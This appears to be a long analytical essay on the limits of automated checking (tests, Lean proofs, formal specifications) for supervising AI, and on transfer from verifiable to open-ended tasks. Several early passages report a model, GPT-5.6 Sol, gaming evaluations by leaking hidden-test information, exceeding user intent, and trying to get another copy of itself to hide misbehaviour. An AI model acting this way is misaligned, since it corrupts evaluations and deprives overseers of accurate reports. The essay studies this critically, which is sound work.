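Such tests have no honest solution, so they show what a model does when it can't succeed, a situation that may be rare in ordinary use. There is some evidence from real work for GPT-5.6, a later OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's system card, it has a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of the model, did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. This category is broader than cheating on tests and includes making up research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved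 services.

### Three time horizons for one model

One in 400 is a low rate, but METR saw far more cheating when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. By that definition, Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

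METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but it also worked out what would happen if it didn't.

| How METR scores the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

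The estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty, although the model and its attempts are the same in each row. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the work honestly, which may be false. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

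METR considers none of the three a robust measurement, but it still had to judge whether Sol could fully automate AI research and development, one of the dangers such evaluations are meant to catch. It concluded that Sol couldn't, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. So although the tasks were all scored automatically, people answered the most important question by weighing indirect evidence. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

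### Can engineers repair the checkers?

The optimists' best reply is that people found all these flaws. A checker returns the same result every time, so an engineer who discovers an exploit can rerun it, change the test and confirm that the exploit no longer works. The improved test then applies to every later attempt. Nobody can use this process to correct a labeller who prefers confident answers, or four maintainers who might decide differently on another day. A broken test is also easier to find than a biased judge, because one correct program that fails or one wrong program that passes is enough to reveal the fault.

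OpenAI adds that AI models are making the search easier. In the second audit, its AI agents ran tests, read the surrounding code and studied earlier attempts to find out why models had failed. The checker could also test for some of the problems METR's reviewers raised. Programs that check formatting have existed for decades, and others measure how much of the code a set of tests runs.

The reply works well for faults that someone has found, but people tend to find the ones that make a test too strict. Those faults cause failures, which prompt an investigation, and that is how OpenAI chose the 138 problems for its first audit. The faults that a model can exploit are those that make a test too lax, and they attract the least attention because nobody has much reason to investigate a pass. Training then reinforces whatever earned the pass.

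In OpenAI's second audit, AI assistance helped least with finding low-coverage tests, which let incomplete work through. Human engineers named such tests as the main problem in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. The engineers could be wrong about some of them, but if they are right, the AI-assisted review missed more than half of these tests.

Repair also takes a good deal of human judgment. The original screening of SWE-bench problems involved about 5,000 individual expert reviews, and the later audit at least 800 more. Besides looking for programming errors, the reviewers had to decide what a vague bug report reasonably asked for and whether a competent developer could have inferred the rest. A test can enforce those decisions only after a person has made them. Writing the requirements in a formal language, as one must for a proof checker, makes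 the decisions more precise, but a person still has to make them.

METR finds Sol's overt cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model seemed to cheat much less, METR says it might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's own incident reports describe Sol trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Repairing tests in response to detected cheating could similarly leave undetected cheating in place. METR's results don't show that this has happened, but a falling rate of detected cheating wouldn't rule it out.

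### When the target is a program

When a model passes a test by exploiting a flaw in it, someone can still find out whether the program works by using it or reading the code. If the model instead exploits a person's judgment, there may be nobody who can notice the mistake, because other people are likely to find it convincing too. This is the main reason to prefer a flawed test to a flawed human judge, and it favours the optimists wherever there is an independent way to check the work.

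In software, maintainers provide a check beyond the tests. They caught patches that had passed every test, but the reference solutions to the problems they reviewed changed only about 17 lines of code on average. Reviewing a much larger change is harder, and the reviewer of a policy memo or a research plan can't run it to see whether it works. People also rely on the checker's results. A manager who reads that all tests passed may never open the code, so a model whose faulty code passes the tests can mislead her without saying anything false.

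The first premise therefore holds for software, but in a form compatible with optimism. Tests miss much of what maintainers want, but an expert can usually see what is missing, and METR's reviewers thought each patch that had passed would take less than half an hour to fix. The critics' case depends on work for which neither is true, where the unchecked part is large and the people judging it make mistakes they can't easily discover.

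## Formal specification as the judgment that remains

A test suite checks a program only on the inputs its author thought to include. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, and a computer can check the proof. This is the strictest form of automatic checking, so weaker forms will also leave to human judgment anything that proof checking does.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Someone first writes a statement, such as "for all whole numbers a and b, a + b = b + a". The statement depends on definitions, here of "whole number" and "+", and many such definitions come from a shared library called Mathlib. The word "sorry" stands in for the proof until someone supplies one.

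Lean treats a statement as a type, which describes what would count as a proof of it, and treats a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if P then Q", for example, is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Checking a proof then means checking that an object has the right type, which is mechanical. People rarely write the whole object themselves. They give commands such as "use induction", and large, complicated programs build the object. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the finished object against the rules of logic. Only the kernel has to be trusted, because it would reject any false proof that bugs in the other programs produced.

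*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind-led collection of 7,559 Lean statements. It counts a proof as correct only if Lean's kernel accepts it, it contains no "sorry", and it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Other tools check that a model hasn't tampered with the code around the statement, for example by redefining a symbol so that the same formula means something easier to prove.

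A proof checker's acceptance of a proof guarantees that the formal statement, read exactly as defined, follows from the axioms. A bug in the checker's kernel could in theory break this guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof is, whether a person or a model wrote it, or how many wrong proofs came first. Acceptance doesn't show that the formal statement means what anyone intended, that the result is new or important, or that an accompanying English explanation is correct.

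### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a developer who wants a program to sort lists of numbers specifies only that the output must be in ascending order for every input. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. Lean would accept a sound proof that it does. The developer left out the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input, because it seemed too obvious to mention.

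Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't help much, since a program could replace every number with zero. The usual repair is to require a rearrangement of the input, in which each number appears as often as it did before:

for every list L, sort(L) is in ascending order, and sort(L) is a rearrangement of L

These two conditions determine the output completely. For example, the only ascending rearrangement of 3, 1, 2 is 1, 2, 3. The conditions don't limit how long the program takes, so a program could meet them by trying every rearrangement until it found the right one, even though twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements. The developer can add a time limit to the requirements. Sorting is a good subject for proof because people who see the full list of requirements agree that it describes the task.

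It is hard to write such a list for "this advice is sound". A blank page satisfies "the memo contains no false statements", and a memo that assumes its own conclusion satisfies "every conclusion follows from the stated assumptions". A more serious attempt would borrow from decision theory and call option a sound if

E_M[U(a)] ≥ E_M[U(b)] for every option b in B

Here M is a model of what each option would lead to, U scores the outcomes, B is the set of available options, and E_M is the average score that M predicts. For a ban on chip exports, M would have to cover smuggling, retaliation and the target country's efforts to build its own industry. U would have to weigh security against lost trade, and B would have to include any better policy that nobody has suggested yet. A computer could check the inequality, but a minister would still have to decide whether to believe M and whether she shared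 the values in U.

The claim "this model is safe" has similar problems. A model that refuses every request satisfies the specification "it never helps anyone build a weapon". A specification that also requires the model to be useful must define useful help in a way that excludes dangerous help, but the same chemistry lesson can be either, depending on who receives it.

### Bugs outside the proof

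Software engineers have used proofs long enough to show where errors survive. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into processor instructions. Its developers used a proof assistant to prove that the translation preserves the code's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and many other compilers on randomly generated programs and found errors in every one. In about six years of processor time, they found none in CompCert's proved optimisation stages, where the other compilers often failed. CompCert's errors were in parts the proof didn't cover, and in one case the developers' formal description of the processor had left out a limit on the size of a number.

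*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems that run across several computers. It traced them to mistaken assumptions about things such as the network, the specification and the verification tools, not to the proved protocols. Both studies are good evidence for proof as a method, but they also show that the remaining bugs are concentrated where the formal description meets something outside it.

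### Open problems that turned out to be easy

Specifications go wrong even in mathematics, which should be the easiest subject to specify because its terms already have exact definitions. Contributors to the DeepMind-led collection have fixed 291 misformalisations, formal statements that don't capture the intended one. Of these, 252 were translation errors. In one, a contributor defined a class of polynomials by requiring every coefficient to be odd. Mathlib gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients above its degree are zero. Because zero is even, no polynomial met the definition.

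The other 39 errors began in the source, which was incomplete or wrong. One example is Problem 728 from the list of open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where a and b are both larger than some small fraction of n, and a + b exceeds n by more than a given multiple of log n. (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.) If a and b both equal n, the two products are identical, so any large enough n gives a solution. The question is only interesting if a + b can't exceed n by much more than log n, and the source left out that limit.

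*Formal Conjectures* also reports an audit of 100 of its statements, mostly solved problems and simple checks. At least 14 were unfaithful to their source. Seven stated slightly different problems that were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. Only the three weaker statements could let a system get credit for a problem it hadn't solved.

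The audit doesn't measure how often AI systems mistranslate, because experts review every contribution. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports an early measurement, in which a model translated 25.3% of competition problems perfectly into a formal language. Models have improved greatly, and contributors now use AI tools for most new statements. Some researchers skip expert review. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark built from conjectures about number sequences, uses an existing set of formal statements without further validation and concedes that some are probably wrong. These errors matter less for comparing models, which are all tested on the same flawed statements, than for claiming a discovery.

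Even a low rate of errors in formal statements can be a serious problem when the correctly stated problems are very hard. According to *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), DeepMind's system AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted. Suppose that mistakes in formalisation had made 3% of such a set, about eleven problems, trivial. The system would probably prove all of those as well, and more than half of its accepted proofs would then be of unintended statements. This is Goodhart's law applied to a perfect checker, because searching hard for accepted proofs selects for mistakes in the statements. When DeepMind runs its automated provers across the whole collection, people who inspect the results mostly find misformalisations.

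A correct statement can also be less important than its label suggests. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes several Erdős problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved in January 2026 and another AI system formalized in Lean. One of them, Problem 397, had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof was valid, but Lean's kernel cannot check whether a problem already appears in the literature.

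### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from OpenAI's evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

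For that 42%, the proofs settle whether the formal statements are true. Mathematicians still have to establish whether those statements match the claims in the manuscripts, whether the results are new and whether they matter. For the remaining 58%, they also have to check the arguments.

The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised fourteen more. Lean is very good at catching sign errors, and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. The same article reports that Kevin Buzzard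 of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of OpenAI's results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. It also reports that he asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The writing is also a problem. One mathematician said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him, and another couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI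 Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

These reactions cover only part of the collection, so they don't give an error rate, but they do show that the work has shifted from producing proofs to assessing them. Producing a proof took the model the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, while experts needed considerable effort just to decide which manuscripts deserved attention.

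The effort needed to formalise a proof is also falling fast. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise the 166-page paper on an earlier OpenAI result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI verified its proof in Lean in 17 hours. The estimate is very rough, and the two figures measure different things: human labour and elapsed time on many machines. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the effort required will soon stop being a good reason to leave a mathematical proof unchecked.

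### The proof and the paper

The Navier–Stokes result also shows how formal specification can go right. The question, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI used the formal version already in the DeepMind-led collection and changed only minor details such as notation. People outside OpenAI had therefore decided what would count as a solution before there was a proof to judge.

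But *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper OpenAI published with it. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds a function by using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean version needs five, so it is a weaker result, and its proof is different. Elsewhere both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean proof gives no assurance that the written proof is right, but they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

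An experiment in the same paper shows how this can happen. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a faulty proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked the model to translate that proof into Lean. It instead returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the kernel accepted it even though it wasn't the argument the researchers had submitted.

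Bastounis and colleagues point out that a system judged only on whether its Lean code compiles has every incentive to replace a faulty argument instead of reporting the fault. Training on that reward would push a model towards true theorems but not towards honest explanations of them. Readers learn mathematics mainly from the explanations, which people would still have to approve or reject by reading. The paper also argues that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a perfect general translator, but it doesn't show that good translators must fail often on ordinary papers.

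### Ways to test a specification

People can test a specification much as they test a program. In each method below, a computer does some of the work and a person has a different question left to answer.

| Method | What a computer can settle | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Prove simple consequences of a definition | Whether they follow | Which consequences the definition ought to have |
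| Try to prove and disprove the statement | Whether it has an easy proof either way | Whether an easy proof exposes a mistake |
| Try deliberately faulty programs | Which ones satisfy the specification | Which programs count as faulty |
| Write the statement twice, independently | Whether the versions are equivalent | Whether both contain the same mistake |
| Translate the formal version back into prose | Very little | Whether the two texts mean the same |

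Over a third of the DeepMind-led collection consists of tests and other supporting statements for definitions. Trying to prove and disprove each statement has also been productive. The Decoder reports that AlphaProof Nexus was effective at catching flawed formalisations. Having two writers formalise the same statement would catch a misplaced bracket but not the missing limit in Problem 728, since both would probably have worked from the same defective source. Back-translation is an even weaker check, because the translation back into prose could itself be unfaithful. *Unit* (2026) describes a proof checker that reports which definitions each step relies on, so that a reader can compare the formal proof with a written one, but the paper concedes that agreement between them can't establish that their arguments correspond.

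These methods still require judgment, but they often replace a hard question with easier ones. A developer who isn't sure whether her specification for sorting is complete can be quite sure that an empty list is not a sorted copy of 3, 1, 2. It also helps to write the specification before seeing any answers. A labeller who compares two answers can fall for the more polished one, whereas a mathematician who fixes a statement in advance can't be swayed by an answer's style, though a model can still exploit a gap in the statement. This is a strong argument for the optimists wherever people can write the specification first and recognise a bad one.

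### Proofs about the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes to extend this kind of assurance to AI systems themselves. It calls for three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a matter of probability, for instance

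P_W(harm) ≤ ε

where W is the world model, "harm" means any outcome that the specification forbids, and ε is a very small number. The attraction is that nobody has to infer safety from good behaviour in tests, which a dangerous system might fake.

Critics focus their attack on the subscript W. Suppose an AI system controls a chemical reactor and someone proves that the temperature will stay below 200°C. The world model assumes that a cooling valve opens within two seconds. If corrosion slows the valve to five seconds, the theorem remains true of the model, but the reactor may still overheat. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that no adequate models exist for the threats that worry people most. A proof that a new strand of DNA will harm nobody would require a model of human biology far more detailed than any scientists have, along with measurements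 of the bodies it might enter.

Supporters can answer that a world model only has to be cautious, not exact. The reactor's designers could assume that the valve takes anywhere up to ten seconds and prove that the temperature stays safe in every case. Sensors could shut the reactor down if it behaved in a way the model ruled out. Engineers already use this approach for machines whose failures they understand, and it should also suit many questions about software, where the relevant world is mostly other code. It is much less promising for a system that talks to millions of people. A model cautious enough to include everything they might do with its answers would probably include some way for disaster to follow, so no useful system could be proved safe.

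Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help build better world models. People would then have to decide whether a very long description of the world, written largely by AI, had left out anything important. If developers trained the AI on whether reviewers approved its world models, it could learn to write descriptions whose omissions reviewers don't notice. Every proof that relied on such a description would still pass the kernel.

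## Uneven progress, and whether skill carries over from checkable tasks

Optimists can accept that tests and proofs leave some of the work unchecked and still expect AI to get better at it. A model trained on mathematical and coding tasks may also become a better strategist, even if nobody scores its strategies. Critics doubt that enough skill will carry over, which is half of their second premise. Much of this dispute starts from the observation that AI improves fastest where developers can check results automatically. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy calls the resulting frontier "jagged". Whether AI will catch up on less checkable tasks depends on why progress is uneven.

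### Signal, money and measurement

One possible reason for the gap is that automated checkers can score far more training attempts than people can. If so, models really are worse at open-ended work, and they will stay worse unless skill carries over from checkable tasks or developers find a better training signal.

Differences in investment could produce the same pattern. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares about 1.7 million software engineering jobs in the United States, with median pay of $133,000, to about 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. Multiplying jobs by pay gives a yearly wage bill of about $226 billion for software engineering and $25 billion for writing. If writing lags because AI developers have less to gain from it, more spending should help it catch up.

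Or the gap could come partly from measurement. People who build benchmarks usually choose tasks they can grade, which Epoch AI compares to searching under a streetlight. Progress on other tasks might be just as fast but unmeasured. Measurement can also overstate progress on checkable tasks. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

A small trial at Epoch AI suggests that checkability doesn't fully explain why progress is uneven. In early 2026, a researcher gave AI agents three tasks from their own job: building a web interface for an economic model, writing an article from supplied data, and copying a finished article into two publishing systems. The agents did very badly at the copying, although it was the easiest task to check. One copied the main text but made up the footnotes. Epoch AI notes that models' time horizons for work done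 through a computer's screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, so the agents probably struggled more with clicking and scrolling than with anything hard to judge.

The article task fits the training-signal explanation better. Even after Claude Opus 4.5 received about forty comments over two rounds, the researcher would have preferred to rewrite its draft from scratch. The researcher found articles much easier to produce than the web interface, but predicted that AI would take a year longer to reach a 50% chance of producing a good enough one, until around the end of 2028. These are one person's forecasts about models that developers have since replaced.

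### Mathematics problems and freelance projects

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. The best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected errors that had affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and it has 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. These corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original set impossible, a model that solved 5% of the whole set would have solved only about 9% of the sound problems.

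The best available equivalent for open-ended work is the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects that paid professionals have already completed, in fields such as architecture, graphic design, animation and data analysis. According to The Decoder, people at the Center for AI Safety compare the AI's version of each project with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when Anthropic's Fable 5 took the lead. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Fable 5 at 15.8%, a difference of less than one project. It also says that the newest models had better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, so the models themselves may not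 account for all of the improvement.

In 14 months, the best mathematics score rose from one problem in twenty to nearly all of them, while in nine months the best freelance score rose from one project in forty to one in six. This fits the claim of uneven progress, but the percentages don't measure speed on a common scale. The same growth in ability raises scores quickly on a benchmark whose problems are all about equally hard, once models reach that level, and slowly on one whose problems vary widely in difficulty. Many of the freelance projects also require models to handle video or three-dimensional designs, which could hold scores down even if the results were easy to check.

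These projects are also less open-ended than strategy. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks as well-defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. A freelancer's client has already decided what to ask for, and deciding that is often the hard part of policy work.

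Composite indices can't settle whether skill carries over from checkable tasks either. An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model, which helps compare models that took different tests. But suppose an index combines thirty tests of mathematics, code and factual knowledge, and a new model does much better on all thirty while giving the same policy advice as before. The index rises exactly as much as it would have if the advice had improved too. Adding an automatically graded policy test might not help, because the grading program might check the figures in a memo but not whether its recommendation was wise.

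### Twelve models and fourteen requirements

If coarse measurement hides progress on open-ended work, finer measurement should reveal it. The forum experiment mentioned earlier is a small test of this. Twelve models tried to reproduce the same research from a 2018 paper on using debate to supervise AI. In that research, a small neural network, the judge, learns to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels. Two players then take turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Both choose their moves by searching through ways the game could continue. The researcher who ran the forum experiment listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many requirements each attempt met.

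Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when judged as right or wrong, and most succeeded from then on. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4 built neither the judge nor the game correctly. OpenAI's o1 was the first to build a real search and debate procedure, in one of its three attempts. Attempts by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly correct but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign on the liar's turns that made the two opponents cooperate. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

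A jump like this can come from steady improvement on the individual requirements of a task. If a model meets each of 14 requirements with probability p, independently of the others, it meets all of them with probability p¹⁴. That is about 4% when p is 0.8, 23% when p is 0.9 and 75% when p is 0.98.

The earliest attempts would have made the task look uncheckable, but once models began to produce partial solutions, the 14 requirements made it possible to rank them. People who see no progress in AI-generated research ideas may be making a similar mistake. If they reject every idea below some standard of usefulness, they won't notice that the rejected ideas are getting better.

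This is one task, with 36 attempts and a list of requirements that one person wrote. The task is mostly code, and the original experiment was already published, so the researcher knew what a finished reproduction should contain. Nobody has a comparable list for a good export-control policy. These results can't show how many other tasks look uncheckable only because current attempts are poor.

### The case for transfer

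Better measurement may reveal progress on open-ended work, but it doesn't explain where it comes from. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects much of this progress to come from transfer. In a February 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compared reinforcement learning with the early history of pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and picked up abilities nobody had specifically taught it. For example, it could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, in effect doing a crude linear regression.

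Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path. It began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks. He said developers add these tasks for breadth, not to teach every skill separately. He reported seeing "substantial generalization" from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones, though he gave no measurements. He was almost certain this would continue, with a little doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. If he was wrong, he expected that AI would be able to do everything verifiable and much of the rest, but not all of it.

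One weakness of the analogy is that GPT-2's training data already included most kinds of text that people later tried it on, since the internet contains strategy memos, novels and nearly everything else people write. A collection of verifiable tasks, however broad, can still leave out the kind of task in dispute. Amodei's account of reinforcement learning also includes subjective rewards, such as those in RLHF, so good results from that mixture wouldn't show that verifiable rewards alone had produced them.

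Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* that it was difficult to name any hard-to-verify field in which models hadn't improved a great deal between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos. He expects training on many varied tasks to teach a general skill of learning on the job, so that a future system could become a good engineer at a chip factory without having trained for it. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that this would extend to politics or running a company. He said a very clever new graduate wouldn't know what to do if put in charge of negotiations with Iran. Greenblatt replied that a fast learner with time to prepare would do quite well, because most fields are fairly shallow.

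Greenblatt's historical point is strong evidence that unverifiable skills have improved, but weaker evidence that skill carried over from checkable tasks. Between GPT-4 and Mythos, developers also enlarged pretraining, improved their data and kept training models on human approval, and any of these could have made essays better.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a similar reply to Amodei. They agree that writing, the usual example of an unverifiable skill that models have acquired, is fuzzy, but say it is easy to supervise because people judge it reliably. They think training on human feedback or on models' criticism of their own work explains the improvement better than transfer from checkable tasks does. This explanation gives little reason to expect similar progress on tasks where human judgment is systematically wrong.

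Writing may be harder to supervise than some suppose. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) says that models optimised for open-ended writing without a verifier tend to produce fluent but low-quality text. If human feedback on writing were reliable, training on it should have reduced this problem more. But the finding would also be a problem for Amodei's view, since it would mean that neither human approval nor transfer from checkable tasks had yet made models good writers.

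Developers could instead train a model on a checkable task that closely resembles the one they care about, which Bowkis and colleagues call a training proxy. For example, if they want a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest, they could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would learn what makes models honest or dishonest. But if those tests are poor measures of honesty, the model will learn to predict a poor measure. To find out whether it had learned more than that, the developers would have to judge the experiments it designs, which is what they couldn't do in the first place. A good enough theory of how models generalise could solve this problem, but nobody has one yet.

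### Training on mathematics and testing on something else

Controlled experiments can separate transfer from other differences between models. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used reinforcement learning to train the open model Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Its average score on four tests they call "non-reasoning" rose from 45.7 to 53.2. When they instead trained it to imitate a stronger model's solutions, the average fell to 29.0 or lower. About 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning came from one test of conversational question-answering, on which the original model had scored 10%.

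Other researchers have found less transfer. According to *Breaking Barriers* (2025), models trained on mathematics or code improved by 11.08% on mathematics and 5.82% on code, but their scores on knowledge-intensive tasks fell by 0.27%. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports negligible transfer from mathematics to other subjects, with larger models getting worse at logic puzzles. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) supports the finding that reinforcement learning damages other skills less than imitation does, but reports limited gains outside mathematics. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on other subjects made a model better at mathematics, but its gains on logic and puzzles came mainly from training on those tasks.

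The starting model matters as well. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and Google's Gemma on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning works largely by changing how often a model chooses each of its strategies. In their mathematical model, the probability of choosing a valid strategy on a new task after training is

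P_after(valid) = P_before(valid and favoured) / P_before(favoured)

where the favoured strategies are those that worked most often on similar questions in training. Suppose that a model advising on policy starts by calculating costs 50% of the time, looking for precedents 30% of the time and asking what the minister wants 20% of the time. Suppose also that only precedents and asking lead to good advice, so the model starts well half the time. If training favours calculation and precedents, this falls to 30/80, or 37.5%. If training favours precedents alone, it rises to 100%, and if it favours calculation alone, it falls to zero. How much the model improved at mathematics doesn't enter into it.

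This formula rests on idealised assumptions, and real training is messier. The trained Qwen model did use fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question, so training can also bring out approaches that were rare or absent.

### From mathematics to open-ended requests

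Most of these experiments measure transfer from one kind of checkable task to another. Even Huan and colleagues' "non-reasoning" tests score models on accuracy. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the disputed question more directly because it tests models on open-ended requests with no answer key. The researchers used the same algorithm to train copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. They varied only the kind of prompt and whether the reward came from a checker or a reward model.

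The scores for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, the two open-ended tests in the table, are the percentage of requests on which another AI model judged the tested model's answer better than a reference model's. MATH500 is a mathematics test with an answer key.

| Training prompts | Source of reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 4.3 | 26.5 | 71.6 |
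| Mathematics | Checker | 29.9 | 64.2 | 79.8 |
| Many subjects | Checker | 35.1 | 65.9 | 77.6 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 34.3 | 65.8 | 78.8 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 47.8 | 73.7 | 78.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 61.2 | 79.4 | 79.2 |

Optimists can point to the second row, where a model trained only on mathematics, with no approval signal at this stage, got much better at open-ended requests. Its gain was 45% as large as the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% as large on Arena-Hard. In a repeat with a model twice the size, the figures were 43% and 59%.

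Critics can point out that adding more subjects raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by only about five points when a checker supplied the reward. General-Reasoner, an existing model trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, scored 30.3. This is some evidence that breadth alone won't carry skill over to chat, although all those prompts were questions with known answers. Chat training, by contrast, almost matched training with a checker on MATH500, even though the reward model never had an answer key. In this experiment, skill carried over more completely from chat to mathematics than from mathematics to chat.

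Both comparisons need caution. The original model had no training as an assistant, so part of its improvement may have come from learning to give a proper answer at all. When Yin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the AlpacaEval 2 scores fell to 8.9 for mathematics and 21.9 for chat. Chat still scored higher, but they didn't rescore the original model, so only one judge was used to measure the gain from mathematics.

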